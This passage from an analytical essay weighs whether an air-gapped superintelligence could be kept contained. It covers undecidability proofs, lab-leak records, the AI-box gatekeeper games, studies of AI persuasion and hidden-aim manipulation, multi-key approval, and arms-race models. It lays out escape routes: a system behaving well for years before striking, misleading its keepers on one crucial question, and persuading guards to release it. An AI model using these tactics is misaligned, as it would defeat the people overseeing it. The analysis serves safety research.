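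Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a system that doesn't age could wait much longer. It could spend years or decades gathering resources and trust, until people depended on it for infrastructure, security and even basic decisions. Much of this requires a system that already runs power grids and financial networks, which a contained system can't do. But a contained system can still build up a record of good advice with little effort, and that makes its keepers less watchful.

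The defender answers that waiting also gives the team time. While the system behaves, researchers can examine its internal workings, offer it fake chances to escape and compare it with earlier versions. Waiting is also risky for the system, because the team can retrain it, delete it or replace it with a successor that has different aims. Yampolskiy's picture of an immortal mind leaves out this risk. A system that expects to be replaced next month has a reason to act this month, perhaps on a plan it considers poor, and the team could exploit this by replacing its systems often.

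How much the extra time is worth depends on what the team can learn in it. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think the two underrate what happens before the first superhuman system exists, and Lawfare's review lists this among the questions their book leaves open. In *contra collier on iabied*, an online dispute about the book, one of these critics argues that people might be fine because progress will be gradual. The critic suspects the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives developers more than one attempt.

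Waiting clearly gives developers more than one attempt at controlling weaker systems, and the failures of 2026 were informative. But those failures were easy to see. If developers correct every misbehaviour they catch, the remaining systems will either behave well or misbehave without being caught, and developers can't tell which from behaviour alone. Waiting therefore seems to favour the team if researchers can learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings, but to favour the system if they have to judge it by its conduct.

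### The proof that no general test exists

The team wouldn't need to catch anything if it could establish beforehand that the system would never do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no procedure can establish this for every program. The Max Planck Society, which employs two of them, announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

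Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is unsolvable. Suppose a perfect tester could correctly determine this for any program and any input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads a program's code, uses the tester to check whether that program would halt if given its own code, and does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own code, it loops forever if the tester predicts that it will halt, and halts if the tester predicts that it will loop. The tester is wrong either way, so a perfect tester can't exist.

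Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm in a few steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always decides correctly whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where *T* can't affect anybody. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm goes on to carry out some explicitly harmful action.
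3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if, and only if, *T* halts on *I*.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* halts. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is a few lines long, and *T* need not be intelligent. To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a system must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the system would then mean checking everything it might run.

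Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They write that approximate checks are possible, but that people would at best have to accept an error rate that can be as small as they like but never zero. They also note that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, which is reasonable, because an error rate of one in a billion is much less reassuring when the system is looking for errors than when they turn up at random. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy goes further and holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. But that standard would rule out every plan, even building nothing and hoping that everyone else does the same.

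### One program rather than all programs

The main objection is that the theorem concerns all programs, while the team has to check only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER also rejects the added assumption, because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that such an AI might still be too complex to predict in practice.

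Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that the same restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support this judgement about usefulness.

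The theorem also has little bearing on air gaps. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. An air gap makes no predictions and blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones, so it fails their definition by being too strict. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a gatekeeper who reads programs before they run can't confirm every safe one, but can keep a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. A team can reject whatever it can't verify, which is consistent with both results but loses some useful answers.

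One of Pérez-Acle's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a single program is safe. A short program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. Watching the program run could reveal that it is harmful, but could never prove that it is harmless. Cases like this were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, which is encouraging for ordinary software, but a contained system that worked against its keepers could write one on purpose.

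Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, and a checker with enough time could go through every state a machine can reach. But a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, which for one gigabyte is a number about 2.4 billion digits long. Setting a time limit doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle shows that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole limit, so checking takes about as long as running the program.

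Another approach is to build a system that people can check from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose assembling AI from parts that have proven properties and always finish running. Every output would also pass through a judge, a program that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default, which guarantees that nothing leaves without the judge's approval. They acknowledge that the judge is hard to write. Judges already exist for formal proofs, but nobody knows how to write one for political advice.

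A guarantee of this kind also lasts only as long as the system stays the same. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people could in principle verify one fixed, finite system, though the work might be hopelessly long, but he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Tegmark's Omegas would have needed a new proof within an hour of switching Prometheus on. A team could forbid modification, but it would then lose the rapid self-improvement that made Prometheus worth building.

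The most useful suggestion for the team may be to prove properties of the barrier rather than of the mind. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) classifies the attacker's claim that a way out exists as Σ₁, which means that a single example proves it. The defender's claim that no way out exists is Π₁, which means that it covers every case, so no number of passed tests can establish it. Better guesses change only how soon the attacker finds a way out, if one exists. A long run of failures therefore can't show whether there is no way out or the attacker hasn't found it yet.

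A proof can cover every case at once. To write one, engineers look for an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step the program can take, and rules out the forbidden event. They have done this for some real software. It is far more realistic for a barrier that people designed to be small and simple than for a superintelligence.

Such a proof moves the risk to its assumptions. The program that checks the proof has to be correct, the underlying mathematics has to be consistent, the definition of safety has to capture what people meant by it, and the real barrier has to match the one in the proof. The last condition failed at OpenAI, whose barrier didn't cover the software service. Proof checkers can have flaws too. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 AI systems helped find several in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and that an OpenAI agent used one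 of them to prove a false statement in two ways. Lean's developers fixed the flaws.

Kang and Kim add that if the routes out of a barrier are few enough to list, people can check them one by one. An air gap is valuable because it makes the list short. The remaining routes run through the people who read the answers, and nobody can write an invariant for them.

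## Whether the researchers themselves will hold to the rule

The plan's third premise is that the people inside, who could open even a perfect air gap, won't. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom doubted this in their 2012 paper on oracles. They called people the weakest part of such a project because people make mistakes, want power and can be manipulated. The desire for power mainly affects what a team does with a system it has contained, but mistakes and manipulation can end the containment itself, even when no competitor is hurrying the team.

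### Mistakes in high-security laboratories

AI developers have little experience of containment. Biologists have kept dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories for decades, and they have a strong personal reason to be careful.

In the summer of 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. The virus came from a research laboratory on the floor below her workplace. She died on September 11 and is the last person recorded to have died of the disease, which had stopped spreading naturally a year earlier.

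An official inquiry led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter found that inspectors had known the laboratory was inadequate. A national advisory group had visited twice and both times recommended that the smallpox work continue, although the facilities fell far short of what the law required. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) also found the building below their standards but asked for only a few changes. Several of the staff had no special training. The medical school had also had a warning in 1966, when another photographer there caught a mild form of smallpox. At least twelve more cases followed in the area, and there is no record of a formal inquiry into that outbreak.

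Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, had told the WHO that the volume of work was falling, when it had risen substantially because he was trying to finish his research before the laboratory closed. Colleagues remembered him as exceptionally conscientious, so a careful recruiter would choose someone like him. Nobody has established how the virus reached Parker. The inquiry concluded that it probably travelled through an air duct, but expert witnesses at the university's later trial thought that highly improbable, and the court acquitted the university.

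After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories six times, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. All six escapes were from laboratories at the two highest of the four biosafety levels. One was in Singapore, one was in Taipei, and four were from a single laboratory in Beijing. According to *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS*, six people caught the virus at work, and seven contacts of an infected worker also fell ill. *SARS Coronaviruses and Highly Pathogenic Influenza Viruses* (Taylor, Wentworth and colleagues, 2005) reports that the last of these outbreaks killed one person.

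The student who fell ill with SARS in Singapore was studying West Nile virus, but the samples were contaminated with SARS. Investigators found poor records, missing or defective equipment, problems with the air filters and too little training.

American laboratories have to report any loss, theft or release of the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous. *Pathogen Security* puts the total for 2004 to 2010 at 727 reports, none of them about a theft. Investigators confirmed only one of the 88 reported losses, a fungus that went missing in shipment. The FBI concluded that it had perished at a shipping company's depot. The other 639 reports concerned releases. Eleven of those involved an infected worker, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and none of the eleven died or infected anyone else.

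About 10,600 people had approved access to these agents in 2010. If that number was typical of the seven years, laboratories reported one release for every 117 person-years of work and one infection for roughly every 6,800. At the same rates, a team of thirty would report a release about every four years and an infection about every 230 years.

These figures leave out incidents that nobody noticed. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes routine blood tests that revealed past infections in laboratory workers who had no known accident. It also describes researchers in 2004 who thought heat had killed the anthrax they were using in vaccine research. They learned otherwise when 49 of 50 injected mice quickly died. None of the researchers became infected, but they had based all their precautions on the false belief that the anthrax was dead.

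Mistakes are still common. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counts 71 confirmed incidents that exposed 132 people, or about one incident a year for every fifteen licensed laboratories. Few such exposures make anyone ill. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports 25 confirmed or suspected infections among 781 people exposed between 2016 and 2022.

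This record may be a much better guide to how often an AI project would make mistakes than to how much harm they would do. Laboratories let things out regularly, and the consequences are usually trivial, partly because a virus doesn't plan. It can't wait for a tired technician, encourage anyone to skip a step, or recognise which of a hundred lapses it could use. An escaped virus also has to spread faster than health officials can respond. In Birmingham they immediately quarantined 260 people and vaccinated more than 500, and Parker's mother was the only other person to catch the disease. A superintelligence might need only one lapse out of 639, and it could try to cause that lapse.

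The comparison is also unfair to the AI team because a network cable is easier to see than a virus and can't infect the people who handle it. A small team with no network equipment in the building could well make fewer dangerous mistakes than a busy virology laboratory. Bedson's case is harder to dismiss, because he didn't act by mistake. He knew what the inspectors wanted to hear, had work to finish, and probably thought he was being careful enough.

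### The gatekeeper games

In 2002 Yudkowsky kept meeting people who wanted to seal an AI in isolated hardware and were sure that nothing it said could make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of them played the gatekeeper, and to pay them a small sum if they hadn't let him out by the end.

The chat lasts at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. He wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly lets him out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including stubbornness. Afterwards both players reveal the result and nothing else. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down after the first two games, though he says he had followed the AI player's restrictions in both.

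Yudkowsky won both games. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July with $20 at stake. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

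Other people have had similarly mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports losing two games after an earlier win as the AI. A software engineer known as Datawitch agreed to play gatekeeper against a housemate and thought losing was impossible. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in, exhausted, after about four hours.

Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because he expects, probably rightly, that readers would say they would have answered differently. But without a transcript, nobody else can judge why a gatekeeper gave in. Readers of Datawitch's account suggested that some gatekeepers may want to publicise the dangers of AI, or may not try very hard when letting the AI out has no consequences. Some also said they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether such wins mostly go unreported. Datawitch replied that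 the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. That is plausible, but it still leaves others unable to check what happened.

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Both his defeats came in high-stakes games, which fits the suspicion that people resist better when they have something to lose. Five games are too few to establish that or to estimate how often a real keeper would give in.

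The games do seem to show at least that a person who has firmly decided to say no can be persuaded over text chat to change their mind. Several people were sure this couldn't happen to them and were wrong, even though their opponents were only human. A keeper's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the keeper will keep refusing.

But the rules also deprive the gatekeeper of a real team's best defences. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can immediately say that the week has passed. The gatekeeper is alone and may not consult friends, and the AI player decides the result of any test of the AI's claims. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but left others to try them. The games are therefore evidence about a lone gatekeeper who can't leave the conversation, an arrangement no sensible team would rely on.

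### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026 researchers could test persuasion with real AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with human experts, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

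The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and about 13 for AI. After two days of practising against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

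In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could also barely tell when their partner had made things up.

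This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the team could limit the system to short answers and take a long time over them. That would remove the advantage these models had, but it might not remove a superintelligence's, which could come from choosing better words as well as producing more of them.

The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. This fading would help a team that waits months before acting on any change of mind, but not one where a keeper could open the barrier the same afternoon.

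Covert persuasion has proved much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their users' views of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a broader scale of attitudes showed a small effect. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

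Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up weren't persuaded any more than the rest, so a passing remark seems to be a weak way to persuade people. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

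This is partly good news for the team. Keepers who refuse to discuss the system's release, and end any conversation that turns to it, would leave the system only the method that worked badly. But they would find it harder than ordinary users to avoid the subject, because they work on the system and its reliability every day. Velez and colleagues also deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not change its training.

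Keepers would also have the advantage of knowing that the system might be trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a short warning cut the AI's effect on opinion by about half. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference. Months of training might protect keepers better than a short warning, but the coached debaters give reason for caution about how much people can learn from practising against a stronger opponent.

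None of these people had promised to protect a barrier, and changing a stranger's mind about housing policy is much easier than getting a guard to break a rule. But the models involved were also far below superintelligence. The evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that the team can't assume its members will resist persuasion, and that their protection comes mostly from how they arrange their work.

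### Releasing the system on principle

Commercial or military pressure is the most obvious reason to release a system, but people with no rival might also release one because they had come to think it was right, even if no one had deceived them.

The simplest reason researchers might release the system is that they believe it is safe. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, separates confidence that a system is too weak to do harm from confidence that it has good values. The first kind should be rare in a team that set out to build a superintelligence. The second is a serious possibility, because many people who favour isolation see it as temporary. Yudkowsky's account of his games opens with an imaginary supporter who wants to keep the AI sealed only "until we were convinced it was safe". Under that version of the rule, researchers can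 release a system that has convinced them it is safe without breaking their promise.

Years of good behaviour would be the natural reason to believe the system is safe, but a hostile system waiting for its chance would behave just as well. A team that first thought a safe system and a hostile one equally likely should therefore still think so ten years later. Few people could reason that way about a system that had helped them every day.

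The team could respond by making the rule absolute, so that no evidence of safety would ever count. This would close the loophole, but if the system really is safe, isolating it forever would waste much of the good it could do. The team would know this, and would have to keep following the rule after they had stopped believing in the reason for it.

Concern for the system's welfare could also lead a researcher to release it. Sotala cites David Gunkel, a philosopher who has raised the question of moral rights for machines, and adds that a designer might want to free a system even while knowing that nothing in it corresponds to suffering. A researcher who wasn't sure would have a stronger reason, because confining a mind that can suffer, possibly for thousands of years of subjective time, would be a grave wrong if it is wrong at all.

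A desperate keeper could also break the rule without any mistaken belief. Suppose a keeper is dying of an incurable illness and thinks there is a 10% chance that the system, once free, would save them and a 90% chance that it would kill everyone. If the keeper cares mainly about surviving, a 10% chance is better than none. Over ten years, some members of almost any team will fall seriously ill or have a child who does. The team can reduce the temptation by asking the contained system for a treatment, but that fails if the treatment takes longer to develop than the patient has left to live.

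Careful recruitment can help guard against misplaced confidence and sympathy by screening out people who are careless about danger or sentimental about machines. But the plan also requires idealists who are strongly committed to helping humanity, and they are the people most likely to be moved by an honest argument that the rule is letting people die or that it wrongs the system. The team could instead hire people who follow rules without asking what they are for, but they would be poor judges of a superintelligence's answers.

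### How good advice becomes control

The team can keep the rule perfectly and still lose its ability to steer the system if its members stop judging the system's advice. They might stop out of laziness or fear of blame.

The system can also end up steering a keeper who reasons well. Suppose a keeper answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, the system answers them correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 20.6% of questions, with the system right on 19.8% and the keeper right on 0.8%. The system is therefore right in about 96% of disagreements. A keeper who wants the correct answer should defer to it every time, and the keeper's own opinion then has no effect on what happens.

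This calculation treats the system's errors as accidents. If the system is working against its keepers, it can give excellent advice on a thousand ordinary questions and mislead them on the one that matters to it. The 99% record would still be accurate, but the keepers could learn almost nothing from it about that one question. They would also have no obvious way to tell which question it was, because the bad advice would come in the same tone as the good advice.

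The change would probably be gradual. At first the team checks every answer and finds no problems. Checking is slow, so the members begin to check only a sample. Later decisions build on earlier ones that the system proposed, until judging a new plan requires understanding dozens of old plans that nobody examined closely. People who once could have done the analysis themselves get out of practice or leave. Nobody ever decides to hand over control, and an outsider may be unable to identify a day when it happened.

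Current models can already steer people who haven't had time to build up trust in them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 120 people in which an AI adviser with a hidden aim got the decision it wanted 65% of the time. The rate was 30% when a second AI system warned the user about manipulation.

A team could protect its judgement by deciding some questions before it sees the system's answer, and by writing down its reasons. It could then at least see how often the system changes the team's mind. But as the system's advice improves, the team loses more whenever it follows its own judgement instead.

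### How many people must agree

Supporters of the plan like a small team partly because it gives the system fewer people to manipulate. A smaller team does lower the risk if any one member can open the barrier alone. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of doing so at some point during the project, independently of the others. With ten members, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With thirty, it is about 26%.

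Requiring two people to act together helps far more than keeping the team small. The barrier then stays shut if no more than one person is willing to open it. For ten members, the chance that exactly one is willing is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1%. Adding the 90.4% chance that nobody is willing leaves a risk of about 0.4%. Even a team of thirty would have a risk of only 3.6%, compared with 9.6% for ten people who can each act alone.

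These figures apply only if the rule covers every way out. Two keys on the main connection are no use if one person can get round them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a night janitor with a mobile phone, whom nobody had thought of as a keeper. The second keeper also has to decide independently, because the risk goes back to nearly 10% if they sign whatever the first has signed.

A deeper problem is that the calculation treats the members' failures as independent, even though the same system talks to all of them. Illness or a lost temper might affect members separately, but an argument that persuades one may well persuade another, particularly when the team has recruited people with similar values and they discuss everything together. The system can also learn from its first conversation how to conduct the second.

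In the extreme case, the system has a 1% chance of finding an argument that convinces everyone, and otherwise it convinces no one. Each member still has a 1% chance of giving in. But the risk is now 1% whether opening the barrier takes one key, two or ten, since all the members give in together.

A milder case may be more realistic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system finds an argument with a 50% chance of convincing each member. If it doesn't find one, each member has about a 0.5% chance of opening the barrier for their own reasons. Each member's overall chance is again about 1%.

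| Members who must agree, out of ten | Risk if members are independent | Risk with a possible shared argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 0.0000024% | 0.62% |

A second key is still worth having in this case, but more keys add little. Almost all the remaining risk is that one argument works on many people, and a team can't estimate how likely that is by asking its members how sure they are. Choosing members with different backgrounds might help less than it seems. When Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants by age, politics, personality and other traits, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of 49 groups. The AI could adapt to each person, so the same sentences may not have worked on everyone, but a contained system could adapt too.

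Mistakes can be shared in the same way. If live anthrax is mislabeled as dead, two researchers who believe the label will both approve the experiment, and a third who relies on the same label won't catch the error.

A team could restore some independence by giving one of the keys to people who never see the system's answers. The system could reach them only through colleagues, who would have to make its case in their own words and at human speed. But these key-holders would know very little about the system, and if all the colleagues who did know it told them it was safe, they would need their own reason to refuse.

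## What competition does to a cautious team

A team with an effective barrier and loyal members could still give up the no-network rule because other projects were getting ahead. The plan's fourth premise is that competition won't make the team do this.

In 1993, Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines. He meant rules built into the machine's mind, but the same argument applies to cutting its network connection. If people have to read every answer and act on it themselves, the system is less useful to its owners than one that can act on its own. Vinge didn't think a ban would help, because even if every government understood the danger, he wrote, forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

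Competition doesn't always favour dangerous products. Drivers avoid cars with bad brakes because they would be inside when the brakes failed. Vinge's prediction is more convincing when the harm falls mostly on people other than the owner, as with a factory that pollutes a river. An unrestricted superintelligence falls between these two cases. If it killed everyone, it would kill its owner too, but the owner might weigh only their own death against all the profit.

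### Release for profit or advantage

Sotala describes how competition might push businesses to give AI more control. An AI running a company could think faster than human managers, handle more information at once and avoid office politics. Companies that gave their AI this control would tend to outcompete those that didn't, so their competitors would want AI that was at least as capable and as free to act. Sotala expects this pressure to start while systems are still narrow and to intensify as they become more general. By the time anyone has a superintelligence, giving it autonomy may be normal.

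The risk of an expensive malfunction should hold some companies back. Sotala thinks it would restrain large, established firms more than startups, which have less to lose and need a way to catch up. He also doubts that big losses deter everyone. Trading firms trust algorithms with enormous sums, and a software fault cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012.

Armed forces have a similar reason to give machines more freedom. Sotala cites reports that the US military wanted to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person orders each possibly lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. With some missile defences, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A contained superintelligence couldn't do that job, because a person has to read its answers before acting on them. The team would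 find the no-network rule hardest to keep in a war or a fast-moving market, where speed matters most.

Tegmark's Omegas managed well with slow products such as films, but they had no outside rival, so we can't tell from their story whether they would have shown the same restraint if they had faced one.

### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this kind of pressure with a small mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution always slows a team down. The outcome depends only on the winner's system, which is a success with probability *s* and a disaster for everybody with probability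 1 − *s*.

A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds first, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much ability matters compared with caution. When µ is 2, for example, choosing complete safety over none sets a team back by half the range of ability.

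Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They begin with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. The equilibrium level comes from asking what one team gains and loses if it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

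1. Its chance of finishing first rises by about ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the extra chance of winning is worth ε*se*/µ.
3. In the share of races it would have won anyway, 1/*n*, the chance of disaster has gone up by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.
4. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is more than 1.

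The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The teams don't cut their safety all the way to zero, because lowering *s* also lowers the value of winning, and at some point a further cut is no longer worth the extra risk.

In the second case, which Armstrong and colleagues call private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not the other teams'. Each team chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they are unlikely to win any other way. The overall chance of disaster is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

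With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The second team therefore stays back as long as *se* is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose safety as high as Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is larger, the chance is that figure plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

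These formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

For this plan, *s* can stand for how strictly a team keeps the no-network rule. At 1, nothing is connected and people carefully check whatever goes in or out. At lower values, they check less or connect the system for some jobs. On that reading, two bitter rivals who know nothing about their own or each other's abilities both keep the rule completely, but five such teams each keep it only to the level of 0.4. Halving the enmity between the five raises this to 0.8.

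More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Secrecy like the Omegas' can make a race safer, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also interferes with the trust teams may need to agree on anything better than the equilibrium. In the five-team race with full enmity, hiding abilities from one another barely changes the risk, which is about 67% either way.

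### A team that refuses to race

Every team in the model is willing to trade safety for speed. The plan's supporters instead imagine a team that keeps the rule whatever the others do. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss such a team, but it is easy to work out from their model how it would do.

In the five-team race with enmity at 1 and no information, the equilibrium level of safety is 0.4. If one team insists on complete safety while the other four stay at 0.4, the cautious team can finish first only if its capability exceeds every rival's by more than 0.6. The chance of that is about 3.4%, compared with 20% if it had also stayed at 0.4. The overall chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%, because another team nearly always wins.

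Lower enmity helps the cautious team considerably. With *e* at 0.5, the other four teams choose a safety level of 0.8, and a team that chooses complete safety needs a margin of only 0.2 to win. It then wins about 12% of the time, which lowers the overall risk from 20% to just under 18%.

A cautious team does better if it starts well ahead and everyone knows it. With public information, the leader can keep the rule completely when its lead is at least *e*, the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, this happens in 25% of two-team races and about 3% of five-team races. When *e* is 0.5, it happens in 56% and 24%. So a team may be able to keep the rule with one distant competitor, but probably not with several close ones.

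On these numbers, the fourth premise is true in a narrow sense if the team is stubborn enough. Competition doesn't make the team drop its rule, but the team usually finishes behind a rival that never had one. What the rival's system could then do to the team is a problem for the fifth premise. A team that cares only about a good outcome, whoever achieves it, would still keep the rule because it slightly lowers the overall risk, but a team that badly wants to be first would be tempted to relax it.

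### Where the model may mislead

The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, carelessness can also slow a team down, because an accident may force it to stop and rebuild. If accidents used up half the time that carelessness saved, cutting safety would bring only half the advantage, and the equilibrium level of safety would double. For five bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's ability, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Precautions that caused less delay would have the same effect. In this model, anyone who found a way to do useful research on an isolated site with half the present delay would do as much for safety as someone who halved the enmity between the teams.

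The other assumption is that the first team to finish determines the outcome. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to do that, but otherwise the other teams keep going and finish their own systems. If all five teams eventually finish at safety 0.8, and their chances of disaster are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A race that looked fairly safe, with a 20% risk of disaster, then has a risk of about 67%. The teams might choose differently if they knew the race would go on. They would lose less by coming second, so they should hurry less, but each team's caution would also do less to protect the world.

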